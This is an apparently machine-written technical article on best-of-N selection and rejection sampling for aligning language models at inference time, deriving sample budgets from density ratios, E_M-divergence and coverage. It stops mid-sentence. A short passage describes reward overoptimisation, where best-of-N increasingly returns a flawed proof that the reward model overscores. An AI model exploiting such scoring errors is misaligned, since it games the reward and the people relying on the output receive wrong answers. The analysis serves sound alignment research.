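# Best-of-N and rejection sampling as inference-time alignment: how many samples are needed to approximate a target policy

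## Aligning a model by choosing among its samples

Inference-time alignment methods get better answers out of a language model without changing its weights. The simplest ones draw several responses to the same prompt, score each one, and return a single response to the user. Alignment by training adjusts the weights until good responses become more probable, whereas these selection methods generate extra responses for every prompt and discard all but one. How many responses are needed to reach a given standard is a fairly tractable mathematical question.

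Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call this approach parallel scaling. They contrast it with serial scaling, where a model writes one much longer output, which allows more computation before it answers. The two overlap, since developers who train models for serial scaling draw many responses in parallel to estimate the reward.

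### The base policy and the reward model

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a fixed prompt, a language model is therefore a probability distribution over complete responses, and the theory uses almost nothing else about the model. Researchers call such a distribution a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. The base policy, written π_ref, is the model that the samples are drawn from. It may already have gone through several rounds of fine-tuning, since the only requirement is that we can sample from it.

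A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers usually train it on comparisons between responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. The standard statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))), where r is the score. Equal scores give even odds, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about an 88% chance of being preferred. Because the formula depends only on the difference between scores, adding ten to every score would not change any predicted comparison, so the data cannot determine where zero lies on the scale.

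The learned score, r̂, replaces the true reward, r*, which the selection method cannot access. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give human preference, a proof checker and a suite of software tests as examples of what r* might represent. Both rewards range from 0 to R. Sriraman and Block doubt that a true numerical reward exists where the only evidence is comparisons, since comparisons show which response is better but not by how much. For most purposes we can assume that it exists, but the doubt matters later, when we judge how good a selected response is.

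### Two ways to select

A selection rule is any method, random or deterministic, that returns one of N sampled responses. The obvious one is best-of-N, which draws N responses independently from the base policy, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. Its only tunable parameter is N. The choice depends only on the ranking of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it.

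Rejection sampling instead starts from a target distribution. It draws responses from the base policy and accepts each one at random, with a probability that depends on how much more likely the response is under the target distribution than under the base policy. It then returns an accepted response, which follows the target distribution exactly if the acceptance probabilities are set correctly. Because acceptance is random, the procedure may reject a high-scoring response and accept a mediocre one. This randomness gives control over the resulting distribution, though it can look wasteful compared with best-of-N.

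In language-model training, "rejection sampling" usually means a fine-tuning method, not the older statistical procedure of the same name. Lambert's textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* describes the steps: generate several completions for each of many prompts, score them with a reward model, keep the top ones, and fine-tune the model on those. This method changes the model's weights, and it need not involve a random accept-or-reject step or an explicit target distribution. Lambert treats best-of-N as a close relative that generates and scores completions in the same way but does no fine-tuning afterwards. The results on sample budgets concern the statistical procedure.

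Rejection sampling dates from 1951, when John von Neumann gave what Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, call the first formal solution to the problem of turning samples from one distribution into a sample from another. Best-of-N for language models is much more recent. The earliest papers that Huang and colleagues cite for it are by Stiennon and colleagues (2020), on summarisation, and Nakano and colleagues (2021), on WebGPT, a system that answers questions using a web browser. Huang and colleagues used Block and Polyanskiy's analysis of rejection sampling to study best-of-N.

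AI companies use selection of this kind on their strongest models. For the "high compute" results in *Introducing Claude 4* (May 2025), Anthropic sampled multiple attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software-engineering problems. It discarded patches that broke the tests visible in the repository, then used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The first step is a crude accept-or-reject rule that always gives the same result for a given patch, and the second is best-of-N on the remaining patches. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 72.5% to 79.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. OpenAI (2026) described GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run in a setting that uses parallel computation at test time. OpenAI mostly treated the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for Pro, but it evaluated Pro separately where it judged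 that the setting could materially change the risks.

### What to aim for

The target policy, π*, is the distribution over responses that we want to sample from or compare a method against. The choice of π* is open, but two targets are common, and both reweight the base policy.

The first is the KL-tilted policy. Suppose one wants high reward but does not want to stray far from the base policy, perhaps because its prose is fluent or because the reward model is unreliable on strange text. The usual compromise is to look for the policy π that maximises

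E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number β > 0 sets the price of departing from the base policy. The maximum has a closed form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities sum to one. An extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 7.4 when β = 0.5. When β is very large, the target is almost the same as the base policy. As β shrinks towards zero, the target concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the base policy can produce.

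*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of the following proof. Taking logarithms in the closed form and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective cancels the log π_ref terms and leaves β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum.

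Much of alignment training is based on the same objective. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the objective covers training on both human preferences and checkable correctness, which differ only in where r comes from, though practical algorithms optimise approximations to it. A sampler that reproduced the KL-tilted policy would therefore produce, for each prompt, the distribution that such training aims for. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) develops a Bayesian reading in which the base policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. On this view, the KL penalty follows from treating alignment as an update of what the model already does, rather than being an ad hoc addition, and it explains why the result keeps the base policy's fluency and diversity.

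The second target is the base policy conditioned on being correct. It suits mathematics or programming, where a response is either right or wrong. Let V(y) be a verifier's estimate of the probability that response y is correct, and suppose that the verifier is calibrated, so that V(y) equals the true probability. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that multiplying π_ref(y) by V(y) and renormalising then gives exactly the distribution of the model's correct responses. Raising V to a power α controls how much the verifier influences the distribution. Setting α = 0 ignores the verifier, and larger values favour the responses it rates highly.

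With a perfect checker, V is always 0 or 1. If the base policy solves a problem one time in fifty, the target makes every correct response fifty times as probable and gives every wrong response probability zero. The KL-tilted policy converges to this same target as β shrinks to zero, if the reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones.

### The density ratio

"Fifty times as probable" is a density ratio. The density ratio of a response y is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the base policy, w(y) = π*(y)/π_ref(y). Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with the rewards below, and the target is the KL-tilted policy with β = 1. The normalising constant is then Z = 3, up to rounding.

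| Response | Base probability | Reward | Target probability | Density ratio w | Chance of acceptance, w/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 1/15 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.3 | 1 | 1/5 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.71 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |

The last column gives the probability of accepting each response once it is drawn. This is the response's ratio divided by 5, the largest ratio, so no probability exceeds 1. The probability that a draw is A and is accepted is 0.6 × 1/15 = 0.04. The same calculation gives 0.06 for B and 0.1 for C. On average, one draw in five is accepted, and the accepted draws follow the target probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

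Block and Polyanskiy state the general rule. If M is at least as large as the largest value of the density ratio w, and the sampler accepts each draw with probability w/M, then accepted draws follow the target exactly and the sampler accepts one draw in M on average. For real models, the largest ratio may be extremely large, or there may be no finite bound. One can cap the ratio at a smaller M, but the sampler then misses some of the target's probability, an amount that the E_M-divergence measures. Selection can make rare responses common, but no selection rule can return a response to which the base policy gives probability zero.

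### Measuring how close is close enough

If exact sampling requires too many samples, the remaining error is usually measured by total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the example, the event "the response is C" has probability 0.1 under the base policy and 0.5 under the target. No other event has a larger gap, so the total variation is 0.4. Adding up the absolute differences in each row and halving the sum gives the same figure.

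Flamich and Wells (2024), who study data compression, defend the choice of total variation (TV) with a guessing game in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation*. A fair coin toss determines whether a response comes from the target or from an approximation to it, and an observer who knows both distributions sees that one response and guesses its source. The best possible observer is right with probability 1/2 + TV/2. At a total variation of 0.02 that is 51%, barely better than chance. Between the base policy and the target of the example it is 70%. The observer guesses "target" on seeing C and "base" on seeing A, while B gives no information. The game matches the situation of a user, who receives one response and not a statistical summary of thousands. Later processing, such as running the response as code or translating it, doesn't help the observer because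 it cannot increase the total variation.

Total variation also limits how much the expected reward can differ between two distributions. Changing one distribution into the other means taking probability away from some responses and giving the same amount to others, and that amount is the total variation. Each unit moved changes the expected reward by at most R, so the two expected rewards differ by at most R × TV. The example reaches this limit because its target moves 0.4 of probability from A, at the bottom of the reward scale, to C, at the top. The expected reward rises from 0.60 to 1.68, a gain of 0.4 × 2.71.

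Total variation distance bounds the absolute change in an event's probability, not the relative change, so an approximation can be close to the target policy and still be much less safe. If the target policy gives dangerous instructions once in a million responses, an approximation within 0.01 of it might give them about once in a hundred.

### What a sample costs, and two questions to keep apart

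Comparing methods also requires a measure of how much sampling they do. Huang and colleagues count the number of draws, N, in what they call the sample-and-evaluate framework. For each response drawn from the base policy, the algorithm receives the response's probability under that policy and its score from the reward model. Sriraman and Block use a version in which the algorithm receives only the response and its score. This is enough for best-of-N. For rejection sampling towards a KL-tilted target, where w(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z, only the constant Z is missing.

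The number of samples, N, is a deliberately crude measure of computation. A ten-word response counts the same as a ten-thousand-word one, and parallel samples count the same as sequential ones, even though they shorten the user's wait. But a bound on N holds for any model, regardless of architecture, and it is possible to prove lower bounds on how many samples any algorithm needs.

The literature often conflates two questions. The first is how well a selection rule with N draws can imitate a given target. Block and Polyanskiy study this question, which is purely about probability and does not depend on how good the target is. The second is how good the target is by the true reward when the reward model that shaped it is inaccurate. Huang and colleagues and Sriraman and Block study regret, the shortfall against a good comparison policy, which depends on the answers to both questions. In expected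 true reward, regret is the target's own shortfall plus an imitation error of at most R × TV. More draws can reduce only the imitation error.

Suppose that response C in the example is a proof with a mistake the scoring missed, so that its true reward is 0 rather than 2.71, while the scores of A and B are correct. The base policy then has an expected true reward of 0.33, all of it from B. A rejection sampler that matches its target exactly also has an expected true reward of 0.33, because it only moves probability from A to C, and both have a true reward of 0. Best-of-N does better at first, because a few extra draws make it more likely that B is sampled and chosen over A. With four draws, the expected true reward is about 0.58. But C is chosen whenever it is sampled, and from twelve draws onwards the expected true reward is lower than the base policy's. With fifty draws, C is sampled more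 than 99% of the time, and the expected true reward is almost zero. This decline is known as overoptimisation or reward hacking.

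## The rejection sampler and its error at a fixed budget

An exact rejection sampler draws until it accepts a response, but a system with a user waiting has to limit the number of draws. With a budget of N draws, the sampler sometimes accepts none of them and has to return something else. If the density ratio w has a manageable maximum, this is the only source of error, and it shrinks exponentially as N grows. If the ratio is very large or unbounded, the sampler has to cap it, which causes a second error that extra draws cannot remove.

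### When the ratio is bounded

Let C∞ be the largest value of w over all responses. With M at least C∞, accepting each draw y with probability w(y)/M gives exact samples, as in the earlier three-response example. Block and Polyanskiy include the standard proof. The probability that the base policy produces y and the sampler then accepts it is

π_ref(y) · w(y)/M = π*(y)/M,

because w is π* divided by π_ref. Adding this up over all responses gives 1/M, since the target probabilities sum to one. So every draw has the same chance of acceptance, 1/M. Dividing π*(y)/M by 1/M gives the probability of y among accepted draws, which is π*(y), exactly as the target requires.

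The draws are independent, so the probability that all N of them fail is

(1 − 1/M)^N ≤ exp(−N/M),

where the inequality holds because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x). If several draws pass, the sampler can return any of them, provided that the choice ignores what they say. Returning the accepted response with the highest reward would change the distribution.

When every draw fails, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues use takes one more response from the base policy and returns it without a test. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses the same rule, mainly as an intermediate step in its proofs. Let F be the failure probability. The output then follows the target with probability 1 − F and the base policy with probability F, so its distribution is (1 − F)π* + Fπ_ref. This differs from π* by F(π_ref − π*) at every response, which gives

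TV(output, π*) = (1 − 1/M)^N · TV(π_ref, π*).

This is an equality and not just a bound. If the base policy is already close to the target, failures do little harm.

This procedure can use N + 1 draws. Block and Polyanskiy instead return one of the N rejected responses at random, which is a slightly worse fallback than a fresh response because the test has already removed some of the responses that the target favours. The difference is equivalent to exactly one draw. Testing the last response and returning it whatever the result is the same as not testing it, so a sampler that must return one of its N draws has the error above with N − 1 instead of N in the exponent. This hardly matters at realistic budgets.

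### Two outcomes

Suppose each response is either good or bad. The base policy gives a good response with probability 0.01, and the target gives one with probability 0.5. The density ratio is 0.5/0.01 = 50 for a good response and 0.5/0.99, about 0.505, for a bad one. The total variation distance between the two policies is 0.49.

With M = 50, the sampler accepts every good response and about 1% of the bad ones. It accepts one draw in fifty on average, but fifty draws are not enough. The chance that all fifty fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the error is 0.364 × 0.49, about 0.178. In practical terms, the sampler returns a good response 32% of the time instead of 50%. After 150 draws the error is 0.024, and after 230 draws it is 0.005, with good responses at 49.5%. (Best-of-N with a scorer that ranks good above bad would return a good response about 90% of the time from the same 230 draws,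 overshooting this target.)

The error halves with about every 34 additional draws. Getting it below 0.01 takes 193 draws, close to the general estimate of M · ln(TV(π_ref, π*)/ε) draws for an error of ε. The budget is only a maximum for a sampler that draws one response at a time and stops at the first acceptance. With N = 230, such a sampler tests about 49.5 draws on average, while one that generates its responses in parallel always generates all 230.

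Setting M too high wastes samples. With M = 100, the sampler would needlessly reject half of the good responses, and its error at N = 230 would be 0.049 instead of 0.005. But the largest ratio is rarely known exactly. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) uses a guessed upper bound on C∞ and conservatively sets M to four times the guess. It allows 4M · log(4/δ) draws for a failure probability of δ. For a guess of 50 and a failure probability of 1%, that comes to about 4,800 draws, compared with about 230 if every ratio were known exactly. Part of the difference comes from having to estimate an unknown normalising constant, which a later section covers.

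### Why the largest ratio can be useless

The ratio can be much larger than 50. For the KL-tilted policy with rewards between 0 and R, it can be as large as exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, this bound is about 485 million, and the actual maximum comes close to it when most responses score near zero and high-scoring ones are extremely rare. Huang and colleagues point out that exponentially tilted policies like this can have an exponentially large C∞ even when the average ratio under the target is modest.

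Longer responses can make the ratio much larger, because it is a product over tokens. If the target makes each token just 1% more probable than the base policy does, the ratio is about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. Sriraman and Block consider a uniform bound on the ratio unlikely for any reasonable target when rewards are not simply right or wrong, because language models now write such long responses.

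The trouble with C∞ is that a single response can determine it. Take the two-outcome example and split the good responses into ordinary ones and one very rare one:

| Response | Base probability | Target probability | Density ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.990199 | 0.50 | 0.505 |
| Ordinary good | 0.0098 | 0.49 | 50 |
| Rare good | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

The target has hardly changed. It still returns a good response half of the time, and 98% of those good responses are ordinary. But the exact sampler now needs M = 10,000, so it accepts one draw in 10,000 on average. After 230 draws it has accepted nothing 98% of the time, and its error is about 0.48, almost the full distance between the base policy and the target. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 39,000 draws. Nearly all of those draws are needed to get the proportions right for a response that the target produces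 once in a hundred times.

### Capping the ratio

The remedy is to choose a smaller M, called the clipping level, and accept each draw with probability min(w(y)/M, 1). The sampler then treats any response with a ratio above M as if its ratio were M.

The E_M-divergence, the target probability lost to the cap, is defined as

E_M = E_{y∼π_ref}[max(w(y) − M, 0)],

where the E on the right is an average under the base policy. Equivalently, take every response with w(y) > M, compute π*(y) − M·π_ref(y), and add up the results. At M = 1 this is the ordinary total variation between the base policy and the target. It falls as M rises and reaches zero at M = C∞. Block and Polyanskiy trace the quantity to Polyanskiy's 2010 thesis on channel coding, the theory of sending messages over noisy lines, and it has since become a standard tool in differential privacy.

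Huang and colleagues analyse the clipped sampler in the same way as the exact one. The probability of drawing y and accepting it is now

π_ref(y) · min(w(y)/M, 1) = min(π*(y), M·π_ref(y))/M.

Summed over all responses, the minimum on the right is the target's total probability less the part above the cap, or 1 − E_M. The acceptance rate is therefore (1 − E_M)/M, and an accepted draw is equal to y with probability

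min(π*(y), M·π_ref(y)) / (1 − E_M).

Clipping takes probability away from responses above the cap, and dividing by 1 − E_M redistributes it over all responses, including those above the cap, in proportion to their clipped probabilities. Under the distribution of accepted draws, each response is at most L = M/(1 − E_M) times as probable as under the base policy. Only responses with a target ratio above L get too little probability, each by π*(y) − L·π_ref(y). Flamich and Wells conclude that the total variation between accepted draws and the target is exactly the E-divergence at level L. This is at most E_M, since L is at least M.

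In the two-outcome example, clipping at 25 gives E_25 = 0.25. The sampler accepts every good response and about 2% of the bad ones, so a third of its accepted draws are good, compared with half under the target. The distance is 0.167, which is below 0.25.

The gap can be much wider. In the earlier problem that the base policy solves one time in fifty, correct responses have a ratio of 50 and wrong ones a ratio of 0. A sampler that clips at 10 accepts every correct response and rejects every wrong one, so its accepted draws follow the target exactly, even though E_10 is as high as 0.8. The formula gives the same result, since L = 10/0.2 = 50 and the E-divergence at 50 is zero. Clipping distorts the result only when it changes the ratios relative to one another, and here there is just one nonzero ratio.

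To get the total error at a fixed budget, add the fallback. The output is a mixture of accepted draws and base-policy draws, so its distance from the target is at most the distance of the accepted draws plus the probability of failure. This gives

TV(output, π*) ≤ E_M + exp(−N(1 − E_M)/M).

Huang and colleagues state a slightly stronger bound, with a factor of 1/2 in front of the exponential, but it is false in general. For the problem that the base policy solves one time in fifty, with M = 50 and N = 50, their bound is 0.184 but the true error is 0.357. The bound holds without the factor, and the mistake affects only constants in their later results.

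### Choosing the clipping level

A high clipping level M makes E_M small but lowers the acceptance rate, so the sampler often runs out of draws before accepting one. With a low M this rarely happens, but the accepted draws follow the wrong distribution. Increasing N reduces only the exponential term, so if M is fixed, the error from clipping remains however large N becomes.

For the three-outcome example with 230 draws, the exact figures are:

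| Clipping level M | E_M | Draws accepted | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.402 | 6.0% | 0.336 |
| 25 | 0.255 | 3.0% | 0.171 |
| 50 | 0.00995 | 2.0% | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1.0% | 0.054 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.1% | 0.391 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.479 |

At M = 50, the sampler loses almost all of the rare response's probability and keeps the rest of the target distribution. Its error is about 48 times smaller than that of the unclipped sampler with the same number of draws.

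At M = 50, adding the errors from clipping and from the fallback overstates the total error. The accepted draws are 0.00995 from the target. In about 1% of runs, the sampler accepts nothing and falls back on the base policy, which is 0.49 from the target. Weighting these distances by how often each case occurs gives 0.015, and the general bound gives 0.020, but the exact error is 0.00995 because the two errors partly cancel. Clipping raises the probability of the ordinary good responses from 0.49 to 0.4949. The fallback nearly always returns a bad response, which lowers that probability to almost exactly 0.49, so only the rare response falls short of its target probability.

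The sharp change around 50 occurs because raising M by one unit lowers E_M by the probability that the base policy produces a response with a ratio above M. Between 25 and 50, that probability is about 0.0098, so each unit recovers nearly one percentage point of the target. Above 50, only the rare response remains, and each unit recovers one part in a million. The acceptance rate keeps falling as M rises, so a good clipping level is one that the ratio almost never exceeds under the base policy.

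To guarantee an error of at most ε, one can choose M so that E_M is at most ε/2 and take N to be at least M/(1 − E_M) · ln(2/ε). For ε = 0.02 in the example, M = 50 and 233 draws suffice. Huang and colleagues state the same result without the constants. If M is the smallest level at which E_M is at most ε, a budget of order M · log(1/ε) is enough. Only the logarithmic factor comes from the risk of running out of draws. M accounts for most of the budget, and it depends on how the ratio is distributed.

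The best clipping level is higher when the budget is much larger. With 100,000 draws, the sampler can use M = 10,000, which gives an error of about 0.00002. If M stayed at 50, the error would still be about 0.01, the same as with 230 draws.

The sampler clipped at 50 returns the rare response about once in 20,000 outputs, which is 50 times as often as the base policy but only 1/200 as often as the target. Total variation does not reflect such relative differences, which would matter if only this response contained an essential warning.

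### Discarding and capping

Block and Polyanskiy's sampler discards every response with a ratio above M and runs ordinary rejection sampling on the rest, so its target is π* conditioned on the ratio being at most M. The distance between this target and π* is the full probability that π* assigns to the discarded responses. Flamich and Wells cap the ratio instead, as in the clipped sampler above.

At M = 50 in the three-outcome example, discarding and capping give nearly the same result. Discarding loses the full 0.01 that the target gives to the rare response, and capping loses 0.00995. At M = 40 the difference is large, because the ordinary good responses are now above the cutoff as well, and a sampler that discards accepts only bad responses. Its distance from the target is 0.5, slightly worse than the base policy's. A sampler that caps at 40 is only 0.061 from the target and accepts 2.2%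 of draws, against 1.25% for the sampler that discards.

For the same M, capping is at least as good as discarding, both in how often it runs out of samples and in how close it gets to the target. It accepts draws below the cutoff with the same probability and also accepts draws above it, so it runs out less often. Its distance from the target is at most E_M, which counts only π*(y) − M·π_ref(y) for each response y above the cutoff, whereas discarding loses all of π*(y). Discarding was enough for Block and Polyanskiy, who wanted the general rate at which the sample budget has to grow. Flamich and Wells used capping to improve the constants.

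Flamich and Wells also prove that no other way of modifying the target improves on capping. Suppose a distribution Q makes no response more than L times as probable as the base policy does. For every response with w(y) > L, Q falls short of the target by at least π*(y) − L·π_ref(y). These shortfalls add up to at least the E-divergence at level L, so the total variation between Q and π* is at least that large. Block and Polyanskiy use the same inequality for their lower bounds. A capped sampler's accepted draws satisfy the condition on Q with L = M/(1 − E_M), and their total variation from the target is exactly the E-divergence at that level, so they attain the minimum.

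A rejection sampler that produces a distribution with largest ratio L needs L draws on average to accept one. Capping the ratio at L therefore gives the closest possible distribution for an average of L draws, if the sampler may run until it accepts. The next section covers the slightly different problem of what a selection rule can achieve with a fixed N.

### Coverage

Much of the recent literature on language models uses a close relative of E_M. The coverage at level M is the probability, under the target, of a response whose ratio is at least M:

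Cov_M = P_{y∼π*}(w(y) ≥ M).

Despite what the name can suggest, a high value is bad, because it means that much of what the target produces is at least M times rarer under the base policy. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines this value as an average over prompts and calls the curve of values as M varies the coverage profile.

Coverage counts all of the target probability at or above the cutoff, so apart from responses that sit exactly at M, it is what Block and Polyanskiy's sampler loses by discarding. Sriraman and Block give the relation to the E_M-divergence:

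E_M = Cov_M − M · P_{y∼π_ref}(w(y) ≥ M).

E_M is therefore never larger than Cov_M, so Cov_M can replace it in the leading term of the error bound. The resulting bound can be very pessimistic. In the three-outcome example, E_50 is 0.00995 but Cov_50 is 0.5, because the ordinary good responses have a ratio of exactly 50. For M just above 50, coverage drops to 0.01 and the two measures nearly agree.

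If a response has a ratio of at least 2M, capping the ratio at M loses at least half of the response's target probability, so E_M is at least half of Cov_2M. Anyone who knows the coverage profile can therefore find a suitable clipping level to within a factor of two. Coverage is also often easier to reason about than E_M because it is a plain probability.

Both measures describe the tail of the density ratio, which neither the KL divergence nor C∞ does well. As Chen and colleagues explain, the KL divergence is the average of log w under the target, and coverage gives the probability that log w is at least log M. In the two-outcome example, adding the rare response raises the KL divergence only from 1.61 to 1.67, although exact sampling then needs two hundred times as many samples. C∞ jumps from 50 to 10,000, but it is determined by that response alone. The coverage profile shows that 99%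 of the target lies at ratios of 50 or less and the last 1% at 10,000.

Chen and colleagues tested this difference by training models on a graph-reasoning task. They took the distribution of the training data as the target and the trained model as the base policy, and measured how often at least one of N sampled answers was correct. The KL divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For small N the two predicted success about equally well, and for large N coverage was the better predictor. On longer sequences, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the length, while coverage did not change. At least in this task, the per-token discrepancies that make the KL divergence grow with length did not increase the share of the target that a sampler with a fixed budget would miss.

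## How many samples are necessary

The clipped sampler tests each draw separately and needs on the order of M · log(1/ε) draws to come within ε of its target. Block and Polyanskiy proved that no selection rule can do much better, even one that compares the density ratios of all N responses before choosing.

### The lower bound

Take any selection rule, and let π_N be the distribution of the response it returns. The rule can return a response y only if y is among the N draws. Each draw equals y with probability π_ref(y), so the chance that at least one of them does is at most N times that. Therefore

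π_N(y) ≤ N · π_ref(y).

No rule for choosing one of N samples from the base policy can make a response more than N times as probable as it is under that policy, even if the target policy is known exactly.

Wherever the density ratio exceeds N, the output must therefore fall short of the target. As in the proof that capping is optimal, these shortfalls add up to at least the E_M-divergence at level N, so

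TV(π_N, π*) ≥ E_N.

In the two-outcome example, the target raises the share of good responses from 1% to 50%. A rule with ten draws can return a good response at most 10% of the time, so its error is at least 0.4. This lower bound falls to 0.1 with 40 draws and to zero with 50, where it no longer constrains the error.

E_M is therefore both the probability lost by capping the ratio at M and a lower bound on the error of any selection rule that uses M draws. Let M be the level at which E_M = ε. With fewer than M draws, every selection rule has an error above ε. With M · ln(1/ε)/(1 − ε) draws, the clipped sampler has an error of at most 2ε, by the error bound for a fixed budget. At ε = 0.01, this is about 4.7 times M. Rejection sampling is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor for every base policy and every target whose ratio is finite.

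### Where the logarithm comes from

The remaining gap is sometimes due to the sampler. To get within 0.01 of the target in the two-outcome example, the lower bound requires 49 draws and the rejection sampler uses 193. A rule that returns a good response whenever it has one needs 67. At 69 draws, the chance of having at least one good response passes 50%, so a rule that very occasionally returns a bad response even when it has a good one matches the target exactly.

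In other cases the lower bound is well below the number of draws needed. Suppose the base policy solves a problem one time in fifty and the target returns only correct answers. Under the lower bound, 50 draws could be enough for an error of 0.01. But a selection rule can only return an answer that was drawn, and the chance that N draws include no correct answer is 0.98^N, which first falls below 0.01 at 228 draws. Rejection sampling achieves exactly this error, so no other selection rule can do better here.

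The lower bound is loose because it adds up probabilities over the draws without using their independence. *Rank-Aware Speculative Sampling for Diffusion Draft Trees* (Bullo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about image-generating diffusion models. Existing bounds based on the hockey-stick divergence, another name for the E_M-divergence, allow any dependence between the draws, and independent draws have a strictly tighter limit. Suppose we draw responses in batches of ten. If we could coordinate the draws so that one batch in every ten contained exactly one good response, a rule could return a good response 10% of the time and reach the error of 0.4. Independent draws sometimes put two good responses in the same batch, so only 9.6% of batches contain any, and the error is at least 0.404.

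There is an exact formula for independent draws. For any set A of responses, a rule can return a member of A only if it has drawn one, so its error is at least

π*(A) − 1 + (1 − π_ref(A))^N.

The best achievable error is the largest value of this expression over all sets A. *Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling* (Khisti, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024) proved an equivalent formula for two draws and conjectured it for more. The paper studies speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts several candidates for the next token and a large model supplies the target distribution. For a finite set of responses, the conjecture follows from the max-flow min-cut theorem. In the corresponding network, probability flows from each possible batch of N draws to the responses in that batch. The only bottlenecks are sets A whose target probability exceeds the probability that a batch contains a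 member of A.

This formula gives the error of the best rule but doesn't provide a practical way to apply it. Finding the rule requires solving a linear program with variables for every possible batch, and Khisti and colleagues use faster approximations even for single tokens. A rejection sampler, by contrast, needs only the ratio for each draw.

The logarithm also disappears if the number of draws can vary. Flamich and Wells consider samplers that can stop after any draw and return one of the responses examined so far. For such a sampler to be within ε of the target, its average number of draws must be at least the level at which the E-divergence equals ε. A capped rejection sampler that runs until it accepts attains this minimum, which is 49 draws in the two-outcome example at ε = 0.01.

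### When only a divergence is known

Anyone who knows the whole curve of E_M knows the necessary budget to within the logarithm. More often one knows at best a single number that summarises how far the target is from the base policy. Most such numbers are f-divergences. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and slope f′(1) = 0, so that f is never negative, and define

D_f = E_{y∼π_ref}[f(w(y))].

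The choice of f determines how heavily large ratios count:

- f(x) = x ln x − x + 1 gives the KL divergence.
- f(x) = (x − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence.
- f(x) = max(x − M, 0) gives the E_M-divergence, for M ≥ 1.
- f(x) = max(1 − x, 0) gives total variation.

The χ²-divergence is easier to interpret through the average ratio C, which is the mean of w under the target. This equals the mean of w² under the base policy, so C = 1 + χ². Huang and colleagues use C to measure how well a base policy covers a better comparison policy. In the two-outcome example, C is about 25, half of the largest ratio, C∞ = 50. Adding the rare response with a ratio of 10,000 raises C∞ to 10,000 but C only to about 125.

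To turn a divergence into a sample budget, note that a convex function lies above its tangents. For every x above M, f(x) is therefore at least f′(M) · (x − M). Averaging both sides under the base policy gives an inequality that Flamich and Wells also prove:

E_M ≤ D_f / f′(M).

So E_M is at most ε as soon as the slope f′(M) reaches D_f/ε. This gives the rate of Block and Polyanskiy: up to logarithmic factors, it is enough to take N of order

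(f′)⁻¹(D_f/ε),

where (f′)⁻¹(u) is the point at which the slope of f reaches u. A function whose slope rises quickly reaches D_f/ε early, so a bound on its divergence guarantees a small budget.

| Known quantity | Slope f′(x) for x > 1 | Sufficient draws | Two-outcome example at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio C∞ | – | C∞ · log(1/ε) | 230 |
| Rényi divergence of order 3 | 3(x² − 1) | exp(D_3)/√ε | 350 |
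| χ²-divergence | 2(x − 1) | χ²/ε | 2,400 |
| KL divergence | ln x | exp(KL/ε) | 10^70 |
| Total variation | 0 | no finite number | – |

The rows for Rényi, χ² and KL omit constants and logarithmic factors. The Rényi divergence of order λ > 1 is D_λ = ln(E_{π*}[w^(λ−1)])/(λ − 1), and its rate is exp(D_λ) · ε^(−1/(λ−1)). At λ = 2 this is C/ε, almost the same as the χ² rate. As λ grows, exp(D_λ) approaches C∞ and the factor ε^(−1/(λ−1)) approaches 1. As λ falls towards 1, the Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence, and the number of samples needed becomes exponential in 1/ε.

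A bound on the total variation distance between the base policy and the target does not guarantee that drawing more samples will reduce the error. Suppose the distance is at most 0.1. The target might give probability 0.1 to responses that the base policy never produces. Every selection rule then has an error of at least 0.1 for any N, and a single draw from the base policy already achieves that. Block and Polyanskiy prove the same kind of impossibility for every f-divergence whose f has a bounded slope. Such a divergence can stay finite even when the target gives probability to responses that the base policy never produces.

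The constants in these rates can matter a great deal. The original theorem of Block and Polyanskiy asks for

N ≥ (2/(1 − ε)) · ln(2/ε) · (f′)⁻¹(4D_f/ε).

By capping the ratio instead of discarding responses above the cutoff, Flamich and Wells reduce this to

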